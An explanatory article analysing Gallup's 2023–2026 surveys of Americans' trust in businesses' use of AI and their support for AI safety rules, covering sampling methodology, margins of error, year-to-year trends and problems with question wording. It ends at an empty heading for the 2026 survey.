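# Gallup and Bentley–Gallup surveys on Americans' trust in AI and support for safety rules

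## Who runs the surveys and how they work

Gallup, the American polling company, runs two series of surveys on what adults in the United States think of artificial intelligence (AI). It runs one with Bentley University, in Waltham, Massachusetts, and the other with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that wants the United States to keep its lead in AI and other new technologies. The Bentley series measures trust in businesses each year. In 2026, 27% of adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year before (Gallup, 2026). In the 2025 SCSP survey, the main result on regulation was that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

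### Bentley University's survey of business

Bentley and Gallup have run their Business in Society survey (the Bentley–Gallup survey) every year since 2022, and they added questions on AI in 2023. Only one of the four chapters of findings in Bentley-Gallup (2025) is about AI. The other three cover the effect of companies on people's lives, whether companies should speak out on current events, and tariffs and buying American.

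Three questions about AI recur in the surveys: how far people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, whether AI does more harm than good, and how it will affect the number of US jobs over ten years. Other questions change from year to year. In 2023, respondents compared AI with humans at nine tasks (Bentley-Gallup, 2023). In 2024 and 2025, they rated their concern about particular uses, such as hiring and self-driving cars, and in 2026 they gave their views on advertisements made with AI. The 2025 chapter on AI contains no question about regulation.

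Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) presents the results as help for executives who want to regain consumers' trust. It is therefore likely to treat low trust as a problem for companies to solve, and it is not a good source for opinion on what the law should require.

### SCSP and its interest in the answers

Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, launched SCSP in October 2021. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) gives its purpose as recommending ways to strengthen long-term American competitiveness while AI reshapes national security, the economy and society. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the request of Congress, and SCSP is largely a continuation of that commission. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive,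 and 14 other staff listed on SCSP's team page had also worked at the commission. SCSP's board members come from both parties' national security circles. Its current and former advisers include the technology investors Ben Horowitz and Reid Hoffman and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

In a statement to the US Senate, Bajraktari said that Henry Kissinger had urged SCSP's founders to copy the Special Studies Project of the late 1950s, which Kissinger led with Nelson Rockefeller and which helped shape American strategy against the Soviet Union. SCSP treats China as the rival, and has warned since 2022 that the United States could lose the technological contest. In its profile on an events website, *The Special Competitive Studies Project*, SCSP says it wants America to win the "techno-economic competition" by 2030 and describes the years from 2025 as the critical window.

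So the sponsor, SCSP, has a stake in how Americans feel about the speed of AI development, but that does not mean it wanted a particular answer on safety rules. It does not simply oppose government action; Schmidt said at the launch that the government "cannot be a passive actor." And because SCSP worries about falling behind China, it is unlikely to have wanted a large majority to favor keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. That makes the 80% result somewhat easier to believe than a majority for speed would have been.

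The sponsor's concerns are easier to see in the choice of subjects. Besides trust in AI, its use and its regulation, the 2025 survey covered whether the United States should have more advanced AI than other countries and whether it is keeping pace with them. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, describe further questions on AI attacks by foreign governments and on autonomous weapons. Gallup also compared the answers on America's prospects in AI with its 1965 polling on the space race, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). People who answer many such questions may come to think of AI as a race between nations, which could affect their answers on safety, depending on the order of the questions. The 2026 edition appears to focus more on AI use, training and jobs, judging by Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities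 for AI* (2026).

### How the Gallup Panel works

The Bentley–Gallup survey draws its respondents from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of US adults who have agreed to answer Gallup's surveys. The SCSP–Gallup survey appears to use the same panel, since Gallup's articles on it direct readers to an explanation of the panel.

Gallup recruits its panel by inviting people at randomly chosen telephone numbers, landline and mobile, or home addresses. People cannot sign themselves up. About 10% of those invited join, according to Gallup (2022). Since about 2012, Gallup has generally taken one adult per household. The panel began in 2004 and had 110,000 active members in June 2022, including English and Spanish speakers.

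For each survey, Gallup usually draws a stratified sample from the panel. It divides members into demographic groups and invites more people from the groups that tend not to reply. About 40% of those invited can be expected to complete a 15-minute survey that is open for a week. Participants receive a payment for most surveys, around $5 on average.

Gallup weights the responses as the last step. Each respondent starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of selection, and Gallup adjusts these weights until the sample matches the adult population by age, gender, education, race, Hispanic ethnicity and region. If adults under 30 were a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the respondents, each of their answers would count about double. According to Gallup's short guide to the panel, the population targets come from the Current Population Survey, the federal government's monthly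 household survey.

### What random recruitment guards against, and what it leaves

Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, whose members find the panel through an advertisement or a customer list and can often join without an invitation. Jenny Marlar, Gallup's director of survey research, described the problems with these panels in an article for Gallup. Nobody knows how likely a given American was to end up in one, so the usual formula for a margin of error doesn't apply. Some members take many surveys for the rewards, rush through the questions or lie about themselves to qualify, and automated programs ("bots") pose as people. Weighting can't correct fraudulent answers. Marlar adds that opt-in respondents are more inclined to say yes and to choose the positive end of a scale. That tendency would inflate a measure of trust.

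Gallup also sells opt-in research and has used it for more than a decade, so Marlar is not simply criticizing a competitor's product.

Random recruitment does not correct for people who decline to take part. If a tenth of those approached join the panel and four in ten members answer a given survey, the respondents are about 4% of the people Gallup first tried to recruit, or less after accounting for people who leave the panel. Such low rates are normal for this method. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 86% of the members sampled from its own randomly recruited panel answered a June 2026 survey, but the cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who refused to join or later left, was 3%.

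A low response rate biases the results only if people who answer differ from those who do not in the opinion being measured, and in ways that age, education and the other weighting variables do not capture. People who distrust large organisations may plausibly be more likely to refuse a polling company, in which case both surveys would overstate trust. Gallup's panel also loses members under 30, Black and Hispanic members, Spanish speakers and people without education beyond high school faster than others. Weighting restores these groups' shares of the sample but cannot show whether the members who stayed think like those who left.

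Both surveys ran on the web, so they also left out panel members without internet access, whom Gallup can reach by post or telephone. According to the short guide, about 80,000 of roughly 100,000 members can be reached by email. Gallup warns that leaving out people who are offline is especially serious when the topic is related to internet use, as AI clearly is.

Question wording also affects the results, however well Gallup chooses its respondents. In the 2025 SCSP–Gallup survey, 39% of adults favoured developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48% opposed it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Both results are valid for the question asked, so news coverage could cite either.

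### Dates, samples and margins of error

The margin of sampling error covers only the error that comes from chance in who is selected. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 19 samples in 20 would give a result within that margin of the figure for the whole population, if there were no other errors. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the margin for a result near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of respondents. For the 3,007 adults in the 2025 Bentley–Gallup survey, this formula gives about ±1.8 percentage points.

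Gallup reported a margin of error of ±2.8 percentage points for its 3,007 interviews, compared with about ±1.8 for a simple random sample of that size. The margin is larger because of the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of a result. The margin grows with the square root of the variance, so the design effect is the square of 2.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 2.4. Unequal weights make the result depend more on some respondents than on others, and the survey was as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,200 people.

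The same arithmetic works for the earlier years. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published margins of error. They are approximate because Gallup rounds the margins to one decimal place.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Adults | Reported margin (points) | Implied design effect | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley–Gallup 2023 | May 8–15, 2023 | 5,458 | ±1.8 | 1.8 | 3,000 |
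| Bentley–Gallup 2024 | April 29–May 6, 2024 | 5,835 | ±2.1 | 2.7 | 2,200 |
| Bentley–Gallup 2025 | May 5–12, 2025 | 3,007 | ±2.8 | 2.4 | 1,200 |
| Bentley–Gallup 2026 | May 4–11, 2026 | 3,270 | not in Gallup's summary | – | – |
| SCSP–Gallup 2025 | April and May 2025 | 3,128 | not in Gallup's summary | – | – |
| SCSP–Gallup 2026 | June 2026 | 3,152 | not in Gallup's summary | – | – |

The sample size and dates for the 2025 SCSP–Gallup survey come from *Key takeaways on Americans' use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025), which summarizes the full report, *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. If the three surveys without a margin of error had design effects like those of the other three, their margins were between ±2.3 and ±2.9 points.

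The Bentley–Gallup surveys became less precise over time. The 2024 survey had a wider margin of error than the one before it, despite having more respondents, and the 2025 survey's effective sample size was well under half that of the 2023 survey. A design effect above 2 is fairly high but not alarming. For comparison, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67 for an AI survey of 1,320 adults, with a margin of error of ±3.48 percentage points.

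The margin of error is smaller for lopsided answers. In 2025 it was ±1.7 percentage points for results around 10% or 90%. Subgroups have larger margins, and with the 2025 design effect, a group of 500 respondents would have a margin of about ±7 points. A change between two years is subject to the sampling error of both surveys. For 2024 and 2025 the combined margin is √(2.1² + 2.8²), or about 3.5 points, so a smaller shift on a question that divides people evenly could be chance.

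### Trust in businesses and trust in AI

The two surveys' 31% figures for trust in 2025 are separate findings. Both come from interviews held that spring, but they are based on different questions.

The Bentley–Gallup question reads: "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The 31% answered "a lot" or "some", and the other 69% answered "not much" or "not at all". The question measures trust in companies, and a person could think the technology is excellent but still expect businesses to misuse it.

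The SCSP–Gallup question was whether people trust AI itself to make fair and unbiased decisions. In total, 31% said they do, with 2% trusting it "fully" and 29% "somewhat". Another 60% expressed distrust, and about 9% took neither side. The share expressing trust is the same as in the Bentley–Gallup survey, but the share expressing distrust is nine points lower. Some of that gap may come from the answer scales rather than a difference in feeling.

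People who use AI are also more likely to trust it. In the 2025 SCSP–Gallup survey, 46% of AI users trusted it to make decisions fairly, compared with 23% of non-users, though Uchida notes that 49% of users still distrusted it. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to use it, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The title of the 2025 Bentley–Gallup chapter, "Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Grows, but Doubts Linger", conflates trust in AI with trust in businesses' use of it, which was the figure that had grown. A year later, trust in businesses' use of AI fell, while Gallup described trust in the technology as low and largely unchanged.

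## Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, 2023 to 2026

The Bentley–Gallup question on trust in businesses' use of AI has four possible answers, from "a lot" to "not at all". The scale has no middle option, so everyone who answers has to lean toward trust or distrust.

The share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly was 21% in 2023, according to Bentley University and Gallup's *Bentley-Gallup Research Shows That Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce* (2023). It rose to 23% in 2024 and 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026. The table shows this trend beside those for the two other AI questions asked every year.

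| Share of US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| Trust businesses "not much" | 41% | 44% | 41% | 42% |
| Trust businesses "not at all" | 38% | 33% | 28% | 31% |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| AI does more harm than good, ages 18–29 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| AI will reduce US jobs over ten years | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |

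The "not much" figures for 2023, 2025 and 2026 are 100% minus the shares giving other answers. The 2026 figure for "not at all" is less certain than the rest because it comes from Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* (2026), a news story that misdates another result from the same survey.

### Which changes exceed sampling error

Trust is well below 50%, so its margins of error are somewhat smaller than those Gallup publishes. The margin for a result p is the published margin multiplied by 2√(p(1−p)), which is 1 at 50% and 0.6 at 10%.

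The formula gives margins for the trust figures of ±1.5 points in 2023, ±1.8 in 2024 and ±2.6 in 2025. If the 2026 survey's overall margin was near ±2.8 points, like the previous survey's, the margin for its 27% is about ±2.5. The margin for the difference between two years is √(m₁² + m₂²), where m₁ and m₂ are the margins for each year.

| Period | Change in trust (points) | Margin for the change (points) |
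|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | +2 | ±2.3 |
| 2024 to 2025 | +8 | ±3.1 |
| 2025 to 2026 | −4 | ±3.6 |
| 2023 to 2026 | +6 | ±2.9 |

The rise in 2024 could be due to chance, but the rise in 2025 is far too large for that. Trust in 2026 was still clearly higher than in 2023.

The four-point fall in 2026 is just outside the margin of error. But Gallup rounds its results to whole numbers, so the real difference between the two samples could be anything from 3 to 5 points, and a 3-point fall would be within the margin. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is suitably cautious, describing trust as down "slightly".

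The share with no trust at all fell by 5 points in 2024, more than the margin of ±2.6, although total trust barely moved. Some of the strongest distrust softened to "not much" trust a year before the share expressing trust rose. The share with no trust at all fell by another 5 points in 2025, also outside the margin, then rose by 3 points in 2026, which is within the margin.

The formula is meant for independent samples, but Gallup draws every sample from the same panel, so some members may have answered in more than one year. People tend to give similar answers when asked again, so an overlap would make the comparison more precise than the formula implies, and the 2026 fall a little more convincing. The effect is probably small, because around 3,000 respondents from a panel of roughly 100,000 would include few of the previous year's respondents unless Gallup deliberately invited them back.

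### The shift among young adults

According to Bentley-Gallup, trust increased significantly in every major demographic group in 2025. The 2026 fall was more concentrated. Among adults aged 18 to 29, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

People under 30 are about a fifth of US adults, so a 10-point fall among them accounts for about 2 points of the 4-point national fall. Trust among everyone else would have fallen by only about 2.5 points, which is within sampling error. The clearest evidence of a loss of trust in 2026 is therefore among people under 30.

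The margin of error is wider for this smaller group, but Gallup's article does not give the number of respondents under 30. With the 2025 design effect, a 10-point fall would exceed sampling error if at least about 350 people under 30 answered each year. A proportional sample would have included around 600. But young people are harder to reach, and if they were only a tenth of the respondents, the fall would be borderline too. It is also the largest fall Gallup reports for any group, and the largest of several changes is more likely than the others to be partly due to chance.

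The other questions make chance a less likely explanation. In the same year, the share of young adults who thought AI does more harm than good rose by 11 points, and the share who expected it to reduce jobs rose by 13, from 62% to 75%. These results are not independent confirmation, because they come from the same respondents, and an unusually pessimistic sample of young adults would be pessimistic on every question. Separate research by Gallup with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures is more useful, and it also found that young adults had become more negative about AI even as they used it.

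Young adults' views of AI's harm began to change before their trust did. In 2023 they were less likely than adults overall to say that AI does more harm than good (30% against 40%). By 2025 they were more likely to say so, although their trust in businesses had risen along with everyone else's. Evidently, young adults could become more worried about AI and still have some confidence in how companies would use it, at least until 2026.

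Republicans remained the most trusting party group, but their trust fell from 41% to 35%. This is weaker evidence of a real decline. If Republicans were a third of the sample, the margin of error for the change would be nearly ±7 points, so a 6-point fall could be due to chance.

### Harm, jobs and particular uses

The question on harm gives stronger evidence of a change in attitudes than the question on trust. The share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose by 8 points in 2026, about twice the margin of error for the change, and returned almost exactly to its 2023 level. It also rose among people aged 30 and over, from about 30% to 37%, on the same assumption about young people's share of the population.

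Most people in each survey have chosen neither side. The share who said AI does equal amounts of harm and good fell from 57% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, and the share who said it does more good fell from 12% to 9%. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a similar shift when it asked about AI's effect on people's daily lives. The share of adults expecting more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, though part of that increase may have come from people who previously had no opinion.

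Expectations about jobs were stable for three years and then worsened. The share of adults expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in 2026, a change larger than the margin of about ±3.4 points. Among people aged 45 to 59, it rose from 75% to 84%. Few adults expected AI to increase the number of jobs throughout the period. The figure was 6% in 2023, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* gives the same figure for 2026. Young adults had been the main exception, but the share of them expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5% in a year.

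Concern about particular uses of AI changed much less, at least while Gallup was asking about it. *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that 85% of adults were somewhat or extremely concerned about AI in hiring decisions, 83% about AI driving vehicles and 80% about AI recommending medical advice. In 2025 the figures were 83%, 81% and 78%, and each fall is within sampling error. Trust in businesses rose by 8 points over the same period. Many of the people who said in 2025 that they trusted businesses must also have been worried about AI in hiring.

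In 2024, adults were least concerned about AI being used for homework or studying, though two-thirds were still concerned about it. In 2025, 56% of people under 30 were concerned about this use, compared with 65% to 78% in older age groups.

People also came to rate AI as more capable. Gallup asked in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse or about as well. The share who said AI drives worse than people fell by 7 points, and the shares who said it gives worse financial and medical advice fell by 6 and 5 points. Most of the shift was to "about as well". Views on hiring recommendations barely changed. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly still fell in 2026, which makes sense if people separate what AI can do from what companies will do with it.

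### Transparency and its limits

In 2024 Gallup gave respondents a list of actions businesses could take and asked which would most reduce their concerns about AI. Fifty-seven percent chose transparency about how businesses use AI, and no other action got more than 34%. HR Dive reported that clarity about data privacy and security was also a popular answer.

The result shows which remedy people preferred from a list, but not whether it would work, because nobody measured respondents' concern before and after a company disclosed anything. Bentley University's *Americans don’t trust the way businesses use AI* overstates this result when it says that 57% would be less concerned if businesses were transparent. People often predict their own reactions poorly, and disclosure might increase concern if it revealed uses they had not known about.

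Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 79% of adults had seen advertisements in the past 30 days that looked AI-made. Almost half (49%) viewed businesses using AI in advertising negatively, 19% viewed it positively and 32% were neutral.

Acceptance depended heavily on what businesses used AI for. If the business clearly disclosed the use, three-quarters of adults accepted AI for helping employees brainstorm or draft advertisements, and 53% accepted it for the final text, images or videos, but 62% found it unacceptable for creating people or voices. Gallup's article has no figures for the same uses without disclosure, so the results don't measure how much disclosure affects acceptance.

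Views of AI advertising differed between groups in the same way as trust. Two-thirds of adults under 30 viewed it negatively, compared with 38% of people aged 45 to 59 and 46% of those aged 60 and over. Among Democrats, 59% viewed it negatively, compared with 36% of Republicans.

### Explanations for the rise and the fall

When the first results came out in 2023, Bentley University and Gallup suggested that people might distrust businesses partly because they did not know or understand AI. The rise in trust two years later seemed to fit that explanation. In Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa attributed the rise to first-hand experience, better technology and more examples of good uses. Mareike Möhlmann, who teaches information systems at Bentley, also thought that exposure and use were building trust.

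The 2026 results don't fit well with the explanation that growing familiarity with AI raises trust. The share of adults who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, yet trust fell in 2026. Some commentators have reversed the argument. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, implies that learning about AI turns people against it, but the article's summary describes only two trends that coincide.

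It probably cannot explain much of either by changing how many people know about AI. Suppose, generously, that knowledgeable people were 20 points more trusting than everyone else. Moving 6% of adults into the knowledgeable group would then raise trust by just over 1 point. The real gap may be smaller. In 2024, nearly seven in ten self-described extremely knowledgeable people had little or no trust in businesses' use of AI, compared with 77% of all adults. This group was as likely as the public to think AI does more harm than good (31%), but more likely to think it does more good than harm (22% against 13%).

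Self-rated knowledge is a weak measure of actual knowledge. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents scored an average of 48% when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. The sample was not random, so the exact percentages may not hold for all adults. Still, the increase from 64% to 70% in Gallup's figures could reflect growing confidence more than growing knowledge.

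Marco Marabelli, another information systems professor at Bentley, attributes the 2026 fall in young people's trust to fear that companies will use AI instead of hiring them and concern about the electricity and water that data centers consume, on Bentley University's page for that year's results. The survey gives the first reason some support, since young adults' expectations about jobs worsened sharply in the same year. But distrust could also contribute to those expectations, because people who distrust companies may be quicker to expect job cuts. Gallup's articles report no question on the environment that could test the second reason.

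Another possibility is that people came to view business in general less favorably. Gallup found that the share who see businesses as a positive force in people's lives fell from 65% to 61% in 2026, about as much as trust in businesses' use of AI. This explanation fits 2025 less well. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose 8 points that year while the general view of business improved only slightly, so something more specific to AI must have been involved.

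The survey data cannot show which explanation is right, because Gallup surveys a new sample of people each year (a repeated cross-section) instead of following the same people. A 4-point fall might mean that 4% of adults lost trust and nobody gained it, or that 14% lost it and 10% gained it. Anything else that happened between May 2025 and May 2026 could also have caused the fall, including news about AI, layoffs, prices and people's own experience at work. With only four yearly results, many explanations will fit the data.

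Gallup could follow the same panel members across two surveys and check whether those who started using AI in between gained or lost trust compared with those who did not. But people choose whether to use AI, and those who choose to may have been growing more trusting anyway. To isolate the effect of use or of transparency, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different experiences.

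### What respondents may mean by "responsibly"

The question does not define "responsibly", so respondents may judge businesses by different standards, such as layoffs, biased hiring software or the handling of personal data. Bentley's experts have also emphasized different concerns. In 2024 Marabelli linked public doubts to algorithms that discriminate, and in 2026 he pointed to jobs and the environment. The question does not define "businesses" either, so respondents could be thinking of a local shop, their employer or a company that develops AI.

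A vague question can still produce a useful trend if people understand it in much the same way each year, but that is harder to assume for AI than for most subjects. In May 2023 ChatGPT was about six months old, and many respondents probably had little experience of companies using such tools. By 2026 most had recently seen advertisements that looked AI-made. Some of the change in the answers may therefore come from people thinking of different uses of AI, rather than judging the same uses differently.

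## The 2025 question on safety rules and speed

In the 2025 SCSP–Gallup survey, Gallup asked adults to choose between keeping safety rules and developing AI quickly. This question addressed more directly whether people want rules for AI and what they would give up to have them, which lawmakers cannot learn from low trust in businesses.

Respondents were asked whether the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI capabilities then develop more slowly, or prioritize developing AI "as quickly as possible", even if that means reducing those rules. Eighty percent chose rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Vigers and Lall paraphrase the question, so its exact wording may differ slightly from theirs.

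If the design effect was similar to those of the Bentley–Gallup surveys, the margin of error for the 80% would be about ±2 points, which hardly matters for so large a majority.

Large majorities of Democrats (88%), Republicans (79%) and independents (79%) chose rules. The 9-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is probably real, since the margin of error for the difference would be about ±5 points if each party made up three-tenths of the sample. In the Bentley–Gallup survey that spring, 41% of Republicans trusted businesses' use of AI. Together, the two surveys imply that at least about a fifth of Republicans trusted businesses with AI and still wanted the government to keep its rules.

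If Democrats are three in ten adults, the three party groups average nearly 82%, slightly above the overall 80%, so people who named no party were probably less likely to choose safety rules.

### Wanting a lead and wanting rules

In the same survey, 79% of adults said it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI is under way. Most people who held these beliefs still chose safety rules over speed. The 80% who chose the rules and the 79% who wanted the lead add up to 159%, so at least 59% of adults, or about three-quarters of those who wanted the lead, must have wanted both.

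One reason is that respondents could call a lead important without giving anything up, while the trade-off question made them rank one goal above another. Many people also cared only mildly about the lead. Uchida reports that 26% of adults under 30 called it "very important", compared with 40% of people in their thirties, 55% of those aged 40 to 64 and 64% of those aged 65 and older. Given the sizes of these age groups, only about half of all adults considered it very important.

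A country that is two years ahead and loses six months to safety testing is still ahead, and it keeps its full lead if its rivals slow down by the same amount. Some rules, such as those on data security, might even protect a lead by making it harder for a foreign government to steal a company's models. People may also adopt AI more quickly if they believe somebody has checked it, which is roughly the connection Vigers and Lall draw between trust and use.

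The goals do conflict if American rules slow American companies while a rival without such rules catches up. Only 12% of respondents thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, while 22% thought it was falling behind, 34% thought it was keeping pace and 32% were unsure. Semafor reports that 15% were confident the country would have the most advanced AI in ten years. The majority support for rules therefore did not depend on confidence in the American lead.

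Most respondents also wanted the United States to develop AI with other countries. Forty-two percent favored working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% wanted the country to work alone. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favor the broad coalition (58% against 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone. Allies who develop AI together could agree on common rules and share the resulting delay, though those rules would not bind China.

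### Trust in AI and the choice

Sixty percent of adults distrusted AI to make fair decisions, 40% "somewhat" and 20% "fully." Trust was more common among people who chose speed (56%) than among those who chose rules (30%). Only about 280 respondents chose speed, so the margin of error for their figure is around ±9 points, but the 26-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Vigers and Lall write that the preference for rules fits with Americans' low trust in AI. Their figures support this less than they might seem to, because the people who chose rules were almost exactly as trusting as adults in general, 31% of whom trusted AI. The relationship is easier to see from the percentages of people with and without trust in AI who chose each option.

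| Choice | Adults who trust AI | All other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules | about 77% | about 81% |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | about 16% | about 6% |
| Unsure | about 6% | about 13% |

These figures are calculated from rounded published shares, so they are approximate, especially in the last row. Rounding could explain the entire difference in the first row. People who trusted AI were more likely to choose speed, but more than three-quarters of them still chose rules. Distrust therefore cannot be the main reason the majority for rules is so large, and a rise in trust would probably not shrink it much.

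The link between trusting AI and favoring speed is only a correlation. Trusting AI may make rules seem less necessary, or enthusiasm for technology may produce both answers. The trust question is also narrow. Someone could trust AI to make fair decisions about loans or job applications and still worry about what hackers or hostile governments will do with it. Vigers and Lall report that 87% of people in the same survey thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. That fear could lead someone to favor either stricter security rules or faster development.

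### Who should write the rules and test the systems

Gallup also asked who should create rules for private companies that develop AI, and who should test AI systems for safety before release. The percentages add up to 123% for the first question and 157% for the second, so respondents could choose more than one answer.

| | Should write the rules | Should test systems |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 54% | 48% |
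| Companies working together | 53% | – |
| Each company for itself | 16% | 37% |
| Independent experts | – | 72% |

About as many adults wanted government to write the rules as wanted industry to. Few wanted each company to write its own, but more than twice as many wanted each company to test its own systems. These answers are compatible because a company's tests don't rule out independent ones, and at least 9% of adults chose both.

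Support for rules written jointly by companies may be weakly held. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll in which 43% of adults said regulations drafted by the industry are mainly designed to benefit the companies, while only 9% said they mainly protect the public.

The 54% for government rules is harder to reconcile with the 80% in the trade-off question. At least 26% of adults must have said that the government should maintain rules for AI but not that it should create them. Some of them may have answered inconsistently. Both options in the trade-off question named the government, so people who wanted companies to write the rules probably chose "maintain" as the nearest answer. Others may have been satisfied with the rules they thought already existed. The 54% is the better starting point for estimating support for new federal rules.

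Vigers and Lall also report that 97% of Americans agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but they do not explain how Gallup calculated that figure. It is most likely the share who chose at least one option for who should write the rules, because it comes just before the three shares in their article, and a direct question would normally leave more than 3% of people opposed or unsure (11% were unsure about the trade-off).

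If that is how Gallup calculated it, the 97% is a weak measure of support for regulation. It would include people, who could be up to 16% of adults, whose only answer was that each company should write its own rules, which is close to no regulation. That calculation would also mean that 43% of adults wanted rules but did not say the government should help write them.

Even if everyone outside the 97% who wanted rules chose speed, they would make up only a third of the people who did. So at least two-thirds of the people who would reduce the rules to develop AI faster seem to want some rules to remain.

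### Objections to the wording

The word "maintain" implies that rules already exist. In spring 2025 the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI safety, and President Trump had revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI that January. There were rules on data security, such as state laws that require companies to report breaches. Respondents may have had these in mind, or may have just assumed that AI was already regulated. People also tend to prefer leaving things as they are, which favors an option to "maintain" over one that involves "reducing" something.

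Cutting rules was also unpopular in another part of the survey. When Gallup asked about policy options for AI, 17% supported reducing regulation, according to Uchida, compared with 23% for tax incentives for AI companies, 40% for more government funding for research and 41% for workforce training. No option won a majority, so the 17% looks lower than it would have on a yes-or-no question, but reducing regulation still came last among the options Uchida lists. The 80% is good evidence that people oppose weakening rules for the sake of speed, but much weaker evidence about whether they want additional rules.

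The question also combines AI safety with data security. Survey researchers call this a double-barreled question because it covers two subjects but allows only one answer. Most people know what a data breach is, and many have received a letter about one, but "AI safety" could mean anything from chatbots that give bad medical advice to the loss of control over very capable systems. A respondent who cared only about their bank details would have chosen rules, and the published results cannot distinguish that person from someone worried about dangerous AI.

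People do seem to support safety measures when data security is not mentioned, though. Gallup's question on testing was about the safety of AI systems, and 72% wanted independent experts to do the testing. Data security is therefore unlikely to account for the whole majority, but it could still account for some of it. Gallup could find out by asking half of a sample about safety rules and the other half the same question about data security.

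A more serious problem is that the question did not quantify the downside of going slower. "More slowly" could mean a delay of three months or of ten years, and respondents did not hear what they would lose in that time, such as higher wages, new medicines or the lead over China. The option for rules named what the rules protect, but the option for speed named no benefit beyond speed itself. Many people who accept an unspecified loss for the sake of safety will object to a specific one.

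In Gallup's defense, the other option was just as vague about how many rules would be cut and what harm might follow. Respondents also expected AI to bring benefits, with 62% expecting it to increase productivity at work, 53% to boost economic growth and 61% to improve scientific research. At least 42% of adults must have expected higher productivity and still chosen rules.

Better evidence comes from the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, which presents people with arguments for and against a policy before asking for their opinion. It surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives, for example in hiring, banking or health care, to pass a government test for illegal discrimination and security flaws. Majorities still supported rules, even though 59% to 69% of respondents found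 the arguments against such regulation convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. The argument about innovation didn't quantify the harm either, and a survey would have to vary the length or financial cost of the delay to show at what point people stop supporting rules.

Neither option mentioned a rival country, which probably increased support for the rules. In the same survey, support for autonomous weapons rose by 14 points when Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations had built them first. An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that the prospect of China leading the world in AI could weaken support for restrictions, though rapid development was still a minority position. If mentioning China moved 14% of adults from rules to speed in Gallup's question, 66% would favor rules and 23% speed. This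 is only a rough estimate, because weapons are a different matter from rules for companies, but the majority for rules is large enough to remain a majority after a considerable shift.

Gallup also offered no middle position, such as keeping some rules and relaxing others. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys on general attitudes to AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can, as 37% did in one Pew survey. A middle option would have lowered the 80% who chose rules in Gallup's survey, perhaps by a lot. It probably would not have reversed the order, since even if half of them had moved to the middle, rules would still have led speed by 40% to 9%. Roser likewise found that wording changed the size of the results, but negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

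Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, as Vigers and Lall acknowledge. People who support "rules" in general may disagree about licensing, legal liability or limits on open models, and the poll cannot show whether they do. Other pollsters have since asked about some specific measures. In Verasight's 2026 poll of 1,690 adults, 89% supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% supported independent review before deployment, and 80% supported giving the federal government the power to block a risky system. These answers suggest that support for rules is more than a favorable reaction to the word. They do not show that Gallup's respondents had these measures in mind, and the summary of Verasight's results mentions no trade-off that respondents had to accept.

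### The 2026 survey

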